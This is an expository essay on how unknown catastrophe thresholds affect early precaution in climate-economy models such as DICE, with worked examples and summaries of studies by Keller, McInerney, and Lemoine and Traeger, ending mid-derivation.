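# Unknown catastrophe thresholds and the size of early precaution, from climate policy to advanced AI

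## How an unknown danger point changes what to do now

In environmental economics, a threshold is a level of some quantity beyond which a lasting harmful change, called the tipping event, begins. The quantity can be the warming of the planet, the carbon dioxide in its air or the phosphorus in a lake. In a tipping event, an ice sheet might start an unstoppable retreat, or a clear lake might fill with algae and stay that way. Lowering the quantity afterwards does not restore the old state on any timescale that matters for policy.

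Economists have modelled such situations since the 1970s. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) traces the work to a 1976 article by M. L. Cropper, which models a society that loses everything once pollution passes an unknown level. Many later models deal with climate, where the question is how much the possibility of a threshold should change spending on emissions cuts today. Published answers range from spending slightly less to setting a carbon price nearly eight times higher. The same question now comes up about advanced AI, with the systems' growing ability in place of pollution.

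Costly precaution that a society takes before it knows the size or position of a danger is a near-term hedge. It is only a first step, because nobody has to settle a century of climate policy at once. A government acts, learns something over the next decade or two, and acts again. Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, described the choice this way and pointed out that any policy adopted now will need revision later. Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt, in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*, applied the idea to abrupt change by comparing moderate with aggressive emission cuts for 1992 to 2002, each followed by a long-term policy chosen afterwards. *Three Prongs for Prudent Climate Policy* calls this approach "act-learn-act".

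When harm grows smoothly, the second act partly repairs a mistake in the first. But if there is a threshold, the first act may cross it, and then whatever the government learns comes too late to prevent the tipping event.

### Measuring the hedge, and the DICE model

In these models, an imagined social planner chooses policy for everyone. The planner starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to possible threshold positions before further evidence. Two common measures reflect the hedge. The abatement rate is the share of would-be emissions that the planner pays to prevent. The optimal carbon tax is the price per tonne that equals the expected harm of one more tonne under the planner's best policy.

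These measures can give quite different impressions of the same policy, because the cheapest cuts come first and each further cut costs more. Suppose the total cost of abatement rises with the cube of the share of emissions abated. The cost of the last tonne then rises with the square of that share, so a tax eight times higher brings only about 2.8 times the abatement. A large tax can therefore produce a fairly modest change in what factories and power stations do.

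Most of the climate models in this literature extend William Nordhaus's DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, describe its 2008 version as a loop. Capital, labour and technology produce the world's output, and output produces carbon dioxide. Emissions that the planner does not abate accumulate in the atmosphere and warm the planet after a lag, called inertia. Warming then destroys a share of output. In every period the planner divides the remaining output between consumption, abatement and investment in new capital to maximise discounted welfare over time. Standard DICE has no point of no return, but gradual damage alone is enough to justify a carbon tax, which is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide for 2015 in Lemoine and Traeger's version.

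### Known thresholds, unknown thresholds and hazard rates

A danger point can enter such a model in three ways, and the differences matter a great deal for the answer.

*Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, by Tsur and Zemel, studies a natural resource that people use and an ecosystem needs, such as the water in a lake. A planner who knows the critical water level never lets the lake fall that far, so the ecosystem never collapses. The planner therefore chooses the same policy whether a collapse would be mild or ruinous.

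That result assumes that nobody may draw the lake down any further after the collapse, so crossing the threshold brings no benefit. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, de Zeeuw and Zemel instead assume that crossing a pollution threshold makes every unit of pollution more damaging, but emissions can continue. A threshold at a very low pollution level is then worth crossing, because staying below it for ever would mean giving up too much, but it is better to stay below higher thresholds. In both cases the planner emits less from the outset than if no threshold were in reach, so even a fully known danger point affects policy long before pollution gets near it.

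In an unknown-threshold model, the danger point is fixed but its level is unknown. The planner in Lemoine and Traeger's model treats every temperature the planet has already reached without harm as safe, and shifts the probability the prior placed on those temperatures to higher ones. Staying at the current level therefore carries no risk. Tsur and Zemel show that such models have a whole interval of resting levels rather than a single best one, and that where a society settles depends on where it started. Inside the interval, going further risks the tipping event, while going back gives up income without reducing the risk.

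Stopping just short of the best guess for a threshold also loses most of its value when the threshold's position is uncertain. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (Pannell Discussions, 2012) gives a numerical example in which a variable is about to rise from 0.49 to 0.51. If the threshold certainly lies between those two values, preventing the rise removes the whole risk. If the position is uncertain, preventing the same rise lowers the probability of the bad outcome by only 4% in this example.

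A hazard-rate model replaces the fixed threshold with a hazard, which is the chance that the tipping event begins in the next period if it has not begun already. Society faces this risk every year it stays at a dangerous level. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the average wait is a hundred years, and the chance of getting through the next fifty without the event is about 61%. A society that gets through them still faces a 1% hazard in year fifty-one, so its survival does not show that staying at that level is safe. Moving to a less dangerous level may lower the hazard.

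Polasky and colleagues use a fishery model to show that a hazard of this kind can call for either more caution or less. If the event wipes out the fish and the manager can't affect its probability, the best response is to fish harder now, for the same reason that a person with a short life expectancy saves less. If smaller stocks make a wipe-out more likely, the manager also has a reason to keep the stock up, so the net effect is ambiguous. If the event only slows the growth of the fish and leaves the existing stock intact, a hazard beyond the manager's influence doesn't change the best harvest beforehand, while a hazard that rises as the stock shrinks always calls for more caution. These clear-cut results are possible because the model assumes constant prices and costs. The precautionary effect can be even stronger in de Zeeuw and Zemel's pollution model, where the best emissions before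 the shift can be lower than the best emissions after it if the hazard rises steeply with the pollution stock.

So knowing that there may be a tipping point is not enough to decide what a planner should do. Tsur and Zemel's later survey, *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (2021), accordingly sorts the models by what conditions trigger the event, what happens to the system afterwards, and what form the damage takes.

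### Learning by research and learning by going further

The "learn" in act-learn-act can mean doing research, or it can mean going further and seeing whether harm follows. Scientists who drill ice cores, put instruments in the ocean and improve their models may find out where a threshold lies without any further warming. In Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014), the published successor to their 2012 paper, the planner learns the second way, by observing how the climate responds in each period. If no tipping event occurs, the planner learns with no extra effort that the threshold has not been crossed, but the planner finds out that it has been crossed only when the tipping event happens.

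Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, uses a finer set of labels: autonomous learning, in which the truth emerges over time; purchased learning, in which somebody pays for research; and active learning, in which people observe the climate and the economy and update their beliefs. These categories overlap somewhat. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, note that uncertainty cannot disappear completely until observations confirm what research suggests.

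Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2007), in *Managing the risks of climate thresholds*, count detection of a threshold as timely only if the warning comes early enough for people to reverse the build-up of greenhouse gases and bring the risk down to a low level. They judged this extremely difficult for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. They also point out that early action to slow warming affects learning, because it leaves more time to make a confident prediction even though it makes the signal fainter.

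Expecting to learn more later often does not change what the planner does today. Webster takes a two-period problem in which the planner picks emissions x₁ now and x₂ later, and compares a world where all uncertainty disappears between the two decisions with one where none does. Let C₂(x₁, x₂) be the costs in the second period. If ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0, today's emissions do not change the cost of emitting one more tonne later, so the best x₁ is the same in both worlds. Today's emissions may still do damage later, but they do not affect the later choice. When Webster ran the comparison in a larger climate-economy model from MIT, expected learning made no difference to the first decision because the links between the periods were so weak.

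A threshold links decisions at two dates about as strongly as anything could, because a planner who crosses it at the first date can no longer choose not to cross it at the second.

### A worked example

A toy problem shows how a threshold affects the best choice, without any climate science. A society chooses the level x of a profitable activity that yields 12x − x². With no threshold, the best level is 6, which yields 72 − 36 = 36. If there is a threshold, going above it causes a one-time loss of L, while stopping exactly at it is safe.

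Suppose the society knows that the threshold is at 3. Stopping there yields 36 − 9 = 27, and continuing to 6 yields 36 − L. Crossing gains 9 but loses L, so the society stops at 3 whether L is 12 or 72. As in Tsur and Zemel's lake, this sixfold increase in the loss doesn't change the decision.

Next suppose the threshold is either 0.5 or 5.5, with equal odds. The average is still 3, but stopping at 3 no longer makes sense, because any level between 0.5 and 5.5 carries the same risk as 5.5 and yields less. That leaves three candidate levels.

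| Level chosen | Yield | Expected loss | Net result if L = 12 | Net result if L = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 0 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 5.5 | 35.75 | L/2 | 29.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 36 | L | 24 | −36 |

With L = 12, the best level is 5.5, which is a weaker hedge than stopping at 3. The best level falls to 0.5 with L = 72, which is a stronger hedge than stopping at 3. Moving from 5.5 to 0.5 reduces the yield by 30, from 35.75 to 5.75, but removes a one-in-two chance of losing L. The move is therefore worthwhile only when L/2 exceeds 30, or L exceeds 60.

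The degree of uncertainty also matters. A little uncertainty about the threshold can make a society more careful than it would be if the threshold were known, while a lot can make it less careful. If the two possible thresholds are 3 − d and 3 + d, retreating from the upper to the lower costs 12d and removes a one-in-two chance of the loss, which is worth 12 when L = 24. With thresholds of 2.5 and 3.5, retreating costs 6, so the best level is 2.5, a little below the 3 that would be best if the threshold were certain. With thresholds of 1.5 and 4.5, retreating costs 18, so the society does better to go up to 4.5 and accept the risk. Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found the same non-monotonic pattern in an ecological model, where the best amount of precaution can first rise and then fall as uncertainty shrinks.

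The example so far has had one date and no learning. Now the threshold is again at either 0.5 or 5.5, but the yield is split equally over two dates, so level x earns (12x − x²)/2 at each. The loss still occurs at most once. If the society learns nothing between the dates, it chooses 5.5 at both when L is below 60 and 0.5 at both when L is above 60, as before.

Now let research reveal the position between the two dates. A society that holds at 0.5 first earns 2.875. Half the time it then learns that the threshold is at 5.5, moves up and earns 17.875. The other half of the time it learns that the threshold is at 0.5 and, for any loss above about 15, stays put for another 2.875. The expected total is

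2.875 + ½ × 17.875 + ½ × 2.875 = 13.25,

compared with 5.75 when no news is coming. Going straight to 5.5 is still worth 35.75 − L/2, since the news arrives after the damage. Setting the two equal gives L = 45. (The exact figure is 45.125, because a society that notices it has crossed may as well move up to 6 at the second date.)

With a loss of 50, the society should hold at 0.5 if it expects news about the danger and go to 5.5 right away if it doesn't. The danger is the same in both cases, but expecting to learn more calls for much more caution early on. Webster reports that the most common argument in the climate policy debate is that we should do less now because we will know more later. In this example, the prospect of knowing more is a reason to do more now, because the information is valuable only to a society that has not yet crossed the threshold.

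The argument can be right under a different rule, though. Suppose the loss occurs only if the average level over the two dates is above the threshold, so that a low level at the second date can make up for a high one at the first. With L = 72 and no news expected, the best plan is 0.5 at both dates. If news is expected, the best first level rises to 1, because the society can drop to zero at the second date if the threshold turns out to be 0.5. Expecting information therefore modestly weakens early caution in this case.

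Kelly and Tan found a much larger effect of this sort in a simplified relative of DICE. Their planner is unsure about the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases, and very high values have a small but non-negligible probability. The model has no sharp threshold. If the planner cannot learn, this uncertainty cuts current emissions by 38% and adds $22.94 per tonne to the carbon tax. If the planner learns from the temperature record, the cut is 19% and the addition $8.84. Learning reduces the extra precaution because observations rule out the extreme values fairly fast, in less than a decade if the true sensitivity is moderate, and because the planner can still correct course afterwards. How far this applies to a threshold depends on whether the warning comes before the crossing and whether inertia leaves enough time to act on it.

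### The jump, and what it mixes together

Models that differ in many respects are easier to compare with a single number, the jump, which is early precaution with the possible threshold divided by early precaution without it. In Lemoine and Traeger's 2012 paper, the tax for 2015 is about $10 per tonne without a threshold. With the most severe version of each event, the tax rises to $13.50 when crossing the threshold may make the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and to $14 when crossing may reduce how much of the gas oceans and forests absorb. The jumps are therefore 1.35 and 1.4. A jump of 1 means that the possible threshold leaves early precaution unchanged, and a jump below 1 means that it reduces early precaution.

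The jump is a ratio, so it depends heavily on its denominator. A tax that rises from $5 to $40 has a jump of 8, while one that rises from $100 to $150 has a jump of only 1.5, even though it rises by $50 rather than $35. The jump is undefined for the toy society because the society takes no precaution without a threshold, which makes the denominator zero. Its precaution is easier to understand as a cutback, meaning how far it stays below 6.

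That cutback is 0 with no threshold and 3 with a threshold known to lie at 3. When the threshold could be at either 0.5 or 5.5, the one-date cutback is 0.5 for the small loss and 5.5 for the large one. Adding a threshold therefore accounts for 3 units of precaution in both cases, while uncertainty about its location subtracts 2.5 units for the small loss and adds 2.5 for the large one. The jump from no threshold to an uncertain one combines the two effects. For the small loss, the society cuts back more than it would with no threshold, but less than it would if it knew the threshold was at 3. This is how Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, can find that uncertainty about a threshold may lower near-term abatement, while Lemoine and Traeger find that a possible threshold raises the carbon tax by 40%. The first result measures the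 effect of uncertainty about the threshold, and the second compares a possible threshold with none.

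## A threshold in the ocean circulation: Keller, Bolker and Bradford

The finding that uncertainty about a threshold can lower early abatement comes from a model of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Klaus Keller, a geoscientist then at Princeton, studied this danger with several groups of co-authors. In their first model, the planner knows exactly how much carbon dioxide the circulation can withstand, and the best policy is to stay below that level. As they added more uncertainty in later versions, the optimal amount of abatement fell, until the best policy did almost nothing to prevent the collapse.

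The circulation depends on the density of seawater. Warm, salty surface water flows towards the North Atlantic, loses heat to the air, becomes denser than the water beneath it and sinks. Fresh water entering the region slows the sinking by diluting the salt and making the surface water lighter. Greenhouse gases weaken the circulation because a warmer atmosphere heats the surface water and carries more fresh water north as vapour. In some ocean models the circulation eventually collapses, and lowering the concentration of greenhouse gases afterwards does not restore it for a long time. The circulation fails at a lower concentration if the gases accumulate quickly, because the deep ocean cannot carry heat away from the surface fast enough.

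### A limit the planner knows

In *Preserving the Ocean Circulation*, a 1999 working paper published in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2000, Keller, Tan and colleagues took the critical level from simulations by the ocean modellers Stocker and Schmittner. They expressed it in equivalent carbon dioxide, which counts other greenhouse gases as if they were carbon dioxide. If the concentration rises by 0.68% a year, roughly its rate in DICE at the time, the circulation collapses at 776 parts per million with a climate sensitivity of 3.5°C, and at 665 with a sensitivity of 4°C.

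They then solved DICE with and without a rule that the concentration must never pass the critical level. The rule prevents the collapse without establishing whether doing so is worth the money.

| Climate sensitivity | Collapse forbidden? | Abatement in 2005 | Abatement in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5°C | No | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| 3.5°C | Yes | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| 3.75°C | Yes | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| 4°C | Yes | 14.6% | 22.8% |

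At a sensitivity of 3.5°C, the jump is about 1.07 in 2005 and 1.19 in 2035. If the total cost of abatement rises with the cube of the abatement rate, the carbon price is about 16% higher in 2005 and 42% higher in 2035. The jump reaches about 3.5 in 2125, when the planner who must preserve the circulation abates 59% of emissions and the planner without that rule abates less than 17%.

The delay comes mostly from discounting. A limit on the carbon dioxide concentration restricts total emissions but leaves the planner a lot of freedom over when to cut them. The model's discount rate on goods starts at 5.9% a year in 1995 and declines to 3.5% by 2295. Even at 5%, a dollar of cost a century away counts for less than a cent today, so the planner leaves most of the cuts to later generations, who are also richer.

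A slower build-up raises the limit, but by too little to give the planner much reason to start earlier. Freezing the concentration for the whole of 1999 would have raised the limit about 130 years later by only 2 parts per million. When Keller and colleagues replaced the speed-dependent limit with a fixed one of 840 parts per million, the best abatement path hardly changed.

A government following this path would have to plan and invest well before the cuts start to rise steeply, rather than wait forty years to act. The small early numbers refer to cuts that have actually taken effect, and the model leaves out the time an economy needs to change course. The working paper cites estimates that putting in place the technology for deep cuts takes around fifty years.

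### How a loss below 1% can justify the limit

Keller and colleagues then calculated the smallest annual loss from a collapse that would make the rule worth its cost. At a climate sensitivity of 3.5°C, it was about 0.86% of world product. Nordhaus had earlier assumed a far larger loss, 60% of world product at 3.5°C of warming, to describe a catastrophe that would justify stabilising the temperature.

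At first sight 0.86% looks too small, because preserving the circulation costs between 2% and 3% of world product a year in the long run. But the same cuts also reduce ordinary warming damage, and for the first century this side benefit is larger than the benefit of avoiding the collapse. Without the rule, the planner has already made every cut that ordinary damage alone pays for. Further cuts lose money, though not the whole of their cost, and the avoided collapse only has to cover the remaining loss. (Stabilising the concentration is also cheaper than stabilising the temperature, which was Nordhaus's goal.)

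Whether a collapse would really cost 0.86% is much less certain. The working paper adds up a few effects:

- The ocean would absorb about 3 billion tonnes less carbon a year. Replacing that with abatement at $20 a tonne would cost $60 billion, or about 0.1% of world product in 2100.
- Fisheries might lose between 0.5% and 10% of ocean food production, which the paper values at about 4% of world product. That gives a loss of 0.02% to 0.4%.
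- Changed temperatures might temporarily cost Western Europe up to 3% of its output, or roughly 0.5% of world product.

Keller and colleagues conclude that the damage probably exceeds 0.1% and could exceed 1%, so 0.86% is plausible, though near the top of what they could quantify. The effects on carbon and fish together come to at most about 0.5%. The case for preserving the circulation therefore depends on the European estimate, which they call extremely problematic to extend to the whole world, and on harms they left out, such as the loss of species.

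### A limit the planner does not know

These calculations assume that the planner knows the climate sensitivity and therefore the correct limit. In reality both are uncertain. In the working paper's example, a cautious planner assumes a sensitivity of 4°C and so holds the concentration to about 710 parts per million. Estimates available at the time implied a 64% chance that the true sensitivity was lower, in which case society would later find that it could have relaxed the limit. A more fragile circulation requires a lower limit, which costs more to meet and is justified only if collapse would cause a larger loss. Preserving it is therefore less likely to pass the benefit-cost test.

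The 2004 paper by Keller and colleagues, this time Keller, Bolker and Bradford, put this uncertainty inside the planner's decision. The planner chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In DICE, the utility of a given year is the population multiplied by the logarithm of consumption per person. Expected utility adds up these yearly amounts, giving less weight to later years, and averages the total over the possible states of the world. For S equally likely states it is

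(1/S) × Σₛ Σₜ L(t) ln c(s, t) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ,

where L is population, c is consumption per person in state s and year t, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future well-being. The states differ in how much carbon dioxide triggers the collapse and in how much damage the collapse does, with the damage anywhere from nothing to 3% of world product.

Keller, Bolker and Bradford find that large emission cuts may be justified to avoid or merely delay a collapse that does little damage, even though its trigger level is uncertain and the planner allows for learning more later. They also find that uncertainty about the damage and the trigger level can lower near-term abatement.

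The possibility of a collapse calls for more early effort, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies can partly offset that increase. The common summary, that an uncertain threshold calls for more early effort, therefore covers only the first effect.

Part of the reason, as in the Pannell Discussions example, is that stopping just short of a best guess removes little of the risk. If every trigger level between 600 and 1,000 parts per million is equally likely, holding the concentration 10 parts per million lower reduces the chance of a collapse by only 2.5 percentage points. If the same restraint kept the concentration just below a known threshold, it would be worth 40 times as much at the same cost.

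Uncertainty also puts some probability on trigger levels at which early restraint has little value. If the true level is very low, staying below it costs more than the collapse would, so the planner does better to cross it, as with the lowest thresholds in de Zeeuw and Zemel's pollution model. If the true level is very high, the economy won't get near it for a long time, and the planner can put off the decision. A planner who knows that the threshold lies in between has more reason to act now than one who must average over all these cases. When the spread is narrow, uncertainty can still increase the reason to act early, as it did for the toy society with thresholds of 2.5 and 3.5.

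Most people would not have predicted this in 1999. Keller and colleagues cited two studies that had found the opposite, that uncertainty about a model's parameters raises the best level of abatement. There is a simple reason to expect that when damage rises smoothly. If damage rises with the square of warming, an even chance of 2°C or 4°C produces average damage proportional to (4 + 16)/2 = 10, whereas 3°C for certain produces 9. The extra damage at 4°C is greater than the damage avoided at 2°C. A threshold breaks this pattern, because passing it by a wide margin does no more harm than passing it by a little.

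The planner's dislike of risk doesn't make up for this, since the amounts at stake are too small. With logarithmic utility, a loss equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 3% of consumption is as bad as a certain loss of 1.504%, hardly more than the average of 1.5%. So if the planner fixes a plan in advance, uncertainty about the damage should barely change it. Most of the effect of uncertainty probably comes from not knowing the trigger level, although uncertain damage matters more when the planner can expect to discover, before crossing the threshold, that a collapse would be harmless.

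The timing of that discovery affects how much the planner should cut emissions beforehand. In the working paper's scenario, the true critical level becomes known in 2090, and nobody learns anything about it before then. By 2090 it would be too late to make more than minor adjustments to the concentration over the following couple of decades. The planner should therefore cut more in the meantime than if better information arrived gradually and in time to act on it, even though the uncertainty today is the same in both cases.

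### 2,401 possible worlds

It takes a lot of computing to average over states of the world, and early studies used between one and a hundred or so. McInerney and Keller (2007), in *Economically optimal risk reduction strategies in the face of uncertain climate thresholds*, tested whether that was enough. They let four parameters vary:

- the damage from a collapse, from 0% to 3% of world product;
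- the climate sensitivity, with an average of 3.4°C and a 95% range from 0.9°C to 12.7°C;
- how quickly population growth slows down;
- how quickly the economy reduces the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of output.

The second parameter, climate sensitivity, also determines the position of the threshold, because a higher sensitivity lowers the concentration at which the circulation collapses. The last two parameters make emissions uncertain, so the planner no longer knows what concentration a given policy will produce. Keller, Bolker and Bradford divided each parameter's range into equally likely slices and used the average of each slice. Seven slices per parameter give 7⁴ = 2,401 states of the world, and fifteen give 50,625.

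Abatement depends strongly on the number of states in the model. With a single state, in which every parameter takes its average value, abatement climbs steeply to about 60% in 2155 and then drops to around 20%, because abatement delays the collapse without preventing it. With 2,401 states, it rises steadily to only about 30% by 2155. Using 50,625 states gives almost the same result.

Uncertainty itself explains part of that gap, but a model with too few states also misrepresents the uncertainty. If the threshold can take only three positions, each carries a third of the probability, and the planner can remove a large risk by stopping just short of one of them. With many possible positions, stopping short of any one removes little risk. McInerney and Keller conclude that more than a thousand states are necessary, and that the conclusions of studies with far fewer, including the 2004 paper,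 may need to be re-examined. The 2004 paper's finding that uncertainty can lower abatement also holds in the larger model, but its specific abatement figures are less reliable because they come from so small a sample.

They then compared three policies: no abatement (business as usual), the policy with the highest expected utility, and the best policy that keeps the odds of a collapse at or below a fixed level. The odds are the share of the 2,401 states in which the circulation collapses.

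| | Business as usual | Highest expected utility | Odds capped at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of collapse within 150 years | Above 1 in 3 | Almost unchanged | 1 in 10 |
| Average emissions in 2055 (billion tonnes of carbon) | 24 | 19 | 5.7 |
| Average emissions in 2105 (billion tonnes of carbon) | 38 | 28 | 2.8 |
| Average carbon dioxide in 2105 (parts per million) | 850 | 725 | 450 |
| Average warming in 2105 | 3.6°C | 3.3°C | 2.2°C |

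The middle column is surprising because the odds of a collapse barely change, even though the planner cuts emissions by about 25% by the end of the century and lowers the average concentration in 2105 by 125 parts per million. So in nearly all of the 2,401 states, the circulation either collapses under both policies or survives under both. The cuts are worth making because they reduce ordinary warming damage.

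### Why the planner accepts the collapse

The planner knows the odds of a collapse and its average cost of 1.5% of world product, but gives little weight to a loss of that size in the distant future because DICE discounts future well-being by 3% a year. If the population stays constant, a permanent 1.5% loss of consumption that begins in a hundred years counts about as much as losing 2.7% of one year's consumption today. Lowering the odds of that loss from 1 in 3 to 1 in 10 is therefore worth about 0.6% of one year's consumption.

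Abatement strong enough to lower the odds that far is much more expensive, and its costs come sooner. Suppose it takes 2% of consumption every year from year 60 to year 99 and nothing after that. On the same scale, this costs about 8% of one year's consumption today, or roughly thirteen times what the safer odds are worth. Less warming would offset part of the cost, but the planner has already made the cuts that ordinary warming damage alone justifies.

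This is also why the working paper could recommend preserving the circulation at a loss of only 0.86%. Its planner knew the limit and could wait until 2125 to reach 59% abatement, when the cost hardly counted. In the larger model, odds of 1 in 10 require abatement to reach about 80% within sixty years. Some of the 2,401 states combine a very sensitive climate with fast-growing emissions, so the planner has to prepare for limits that are much lower and reached much sooner.

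The choice of discount rate is open to challenge. At 1% a year instead of 3%, the same future loss counts about twenty-one times as much. McInerney and Keller expect that a lower rate, together with a better account of how clean technology improves, would lead to more abatement and lower odds of a collapse. But the atmosphere may change less than abatement does. A planner who cares more about the future also saves and invests more, so the economy grows larger and emits more before abatement. When Keller and colleagues cut the discount rate by two-thirds in the model without the ocean limit, the build-up of carbon dioxide until 2165 fell by less than 9%. That version contains no collapse to avoid, so it omits the main reason a patient planner would cut emissions further.

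### A cap on the odds

A planner who maximises expected utility weighs the risk of a collapse against other costs, and will accept any odds of collapse if lowering them costs too much. With a cap, somebody first decides which odds are acceptable, and the model then finds the best policy within that limit. McInerney and Keller point out that engineers often design dikes, reservoirs and nuclear power stations this way, because the harm from a failure is hard to value in money or because nobody trusts the probabilities enough to base the whole decision on them.

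The difference is easy to see in the mathematics. Write EU for expected utility and P for the odds of a collapse. In simple cases, the best policy with P no higher than 1 in 10 is also the policy that maximises

EU − λP

for some number λ. The cap therefore acts as an extra charge on the odds, on top of the damage that EU already includes. In the usual approach, the planner estimates the harm and the odds follow from it. With a cap, the planner sets the odds and λ becomes whatever it has to be to reach them. If λ looks absurdly high, either the cap is too strict or the damage estimate has missed something important.

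In the model, capping the odds at 1 in 10 requires about 80% abatement within sixty years, and capping them at 1 in 100 requires almost 90% within forty. McInerney and Keller leave open whether the world could decarbonise that fast. Going from the unconstrained optimum to the 1 in 10 cap means transforming the whole energy system, but tightening the cap to 1 in 100 takes less than 10 percentage points of additional abatement, although the cuts have to come twenty years earlier.

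A cap has its own weaknesses. The model gives no basis for choosing a limit of 1 in 10 over 1 in 20, and the cap is the same whether a collapse would cost 0.1% or 3% of world product. The United Nations climate convention aims to "prevent" dangerous interference with the climate, but no policy in this model can guarantee that the circulation survives, so even a government that takes the convention literally has to choose some level of risk.

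A cap still requires believable probabilities. All the odds above come from one ocean model in which the circulation is sensitive to warming. Other models contained stabilising feedbacks that made it almost insensitive, and in 2007 there was no good way to tell which kind was right. McInerney and Keller calculate that giving both kinds equal weight would halve the odds of a collapse, from more than 1 in 3 to more than 1 in 6. A cap of 1 in 10 would then be much easier to meet, because it would allow odds of 1 in 5 in the sensitive model. Because these odds depend so heavily on ocean models from around 2000, they illustrate how the planner's problem works and should not be read as a forecast for the real Atlantic.

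The planner in this model also commits to a single path for all 2,401 states and never revises it. McInerney and Keller list this among the model's limitations and expect future observations to narrow the uncertainty about how sensitive the circulation is. If the planner could revise its path, it would not have to choose immediately between 25% abatement by 2100 and near-complete decarbonisation by the 2060s. It could begin with cuts that keep the 1-in-10 path within reach, then decide whether to follow that path once the observations come in.

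## Learning the threshold by warming: Lemoine and Traeger

Unlike McInerney and Keller's planner, Lemoine and Traeger's planner in DICE chooses again every year, after seeing whether the warming so far has crossed the threshold. The threshold is a global temperature, and crossing it changes the climate itself, whereas the collapse of the ocean circulation in McInerney and Keller's model only removed a share of output.

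The 2012 working paper studies two tipping events, one at a time. In the first, melting ice sheets or methane from thawing ground raise climate sensitivity from 3°C to 4°C, 5°C or 6°C. In the second, oceans, soils and forests absorb 25%, 50% or 75% less carbon dioxide. The planner knows which event is possible and what it would do, but not the temperature that triggers it.

### Solving the changed world first

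The welfare lost to tipping depends on how well the planner responds afterwards, so Lemoine and Traeger first solve the planner's problem for the world after tipping. For each combination of capital, carbon dioxide, temperature and year, they calculate V₁, the most welfare the planner can still achieve under the new climate. That world has no further threshold, so the problem is the ordinary DICE model with worse parameters.

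They then solve for V₀, the value of a world that has not tipped:

V₀(Sₜ) = max { u(cₜ) + β E[(1 − h) V₀(Sₜ₊₁) + h V₁(Sₜ₊₁)] }.

S is the state of the world (capital, carbon dioxide, temperature and the year), u(c) is the utility of this year's consumption, β is the discount factor, and E averages over ordinary year-to-year swings in temperature. The hazard h is the chance of crossing the threshold before next year. The planner chooses consumption and abatement to maximize this year's welfare plus welfare from next year on. Next year brings the old climate with probability 1 − h and the new one with probability h. V₀ appears on both sides because the value of being safe this year includes the chance of being safe next year. The computer solves for V₀ by starting from a guess and recalculating until the answer stops changing.

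The loss from tipping is V₀ − V₁, which Lemoine and Traeger calculate rather than assume. When tipping raises climate sensitivity, the loss grows with the amount of carbon dioxide already in the air. If tipping happens early, the planner can respond with sharp abatement and keep the concentration from rising much further, but if it happens late, a large stock of gas is already in the air and now warms the planet more. When tipping weakens carbon sinks, the loss is large even if it happens early, because in severe cases land and ocean can for a while release more carbon than they absorb, whatever the planner does.

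These losses are serious but not ruinous. Damage in the model is 0.28% of output times the square of warming, so 2.5°C costs about 1.75% of output. If the climate sensitivity doubled and warming eventually reached 5°C, the cost would be 7%. The planner would avoid part of that loss by cutting emissions more after the event.

### Why surviving makes the next step riskier

The planner gives every temperature between the highest reached so far, T, and an upper bound, B, the same chance of being the threshold. If next year's temperature is T′, the hazard is

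h = (T′ − T)/(B − T),

or zero if T′ is no higher than T. In the main runs B is 4.27°C. Warming in 2005 was 0.73°C, so the average of the possible thresholds is 2.5°C.

| Upper bound B | Risk of a 0.1°C step from 0.73°C | Risk of a 0.1°C step from 2.5°C | Chance in 2005 that the threshold is above 3.33°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 4.4% | 20% | 0% |
| 4.27°C | 2.8% | 5.6% | 27% |
| 9°C | 1.2% | 1.5% | 69% |

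In the middle row, each 0.1°C slice between 0.73°C and 4.27°C holds about 2.8% of the probability in 2005. If warming reaches 2.5°C without harm, half of the slices are ruled out and the probability of each remaining slice doubles to 5.6%. The next 0.1°C of warming is then twice as dangerous as the first was. Reaching 2.5°C safely is still good news, because the average possible threshold has risen from 2.5°C to about 3.4°C.

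This depends on the planner being certain that a threshold exists below B. *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) uses the same kind of prior. Wiskich points out that the best tax goes to infinity as the temperature approaches B, because tipping becomes certain, and he calls this an artefact of the assumption. It has little effect on Lemoine and Traeger's main runs, where the temperature stays well below 4.27°C, but it matters more when B is 3°C.

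Learning from survival can also hold down the carbon price. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), the planner doesn't know whether warming can cause a catastrophe at all. If it can, the catastrophe could happen at any time once warming is large enough, so each year without one makes it more likely that warming is harmless in this respect. The carbon price then grows more slowly than the economy and may even fall. But at the speed of learning that Gerlagh and Liski consider realistic, the effect is so weak that the price still grows roughly in line with the economy for the next hundred years.

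The table also shows why a vaguer prior weakens the hedge. The best path in a model without a threshold peaks at 3.33°C, so the planner would never have reached a threshold above that. Raising B to 9°C puts 69% of the probability above 3.33°C and spreads the rest thinly below it, so avoiding a given amount of warming removes much less risk. As B rises, the best policy approaches the one without a threshold.

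But raising B both widens the range and raises the average threshold, from 2.5°C to about 4.9°C, because the lower end of the range is fixed at the current temperature. The hedge is therefore weaker partly because the danger is further away, and the experiment doesn't show how much the hedge would weaken if only the spread increased.

### Two ways a threshold makes emissions costlier

Emitting one more tonne raises consumption today and lowers welfare later. A threshold adds two terms to the later cost. If e stands for emissions, the terms for the coming year are

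h × (∂V₀/∂e − ∂V₁/∂e) + (∂h/∂e) × (V₀ − V₁).

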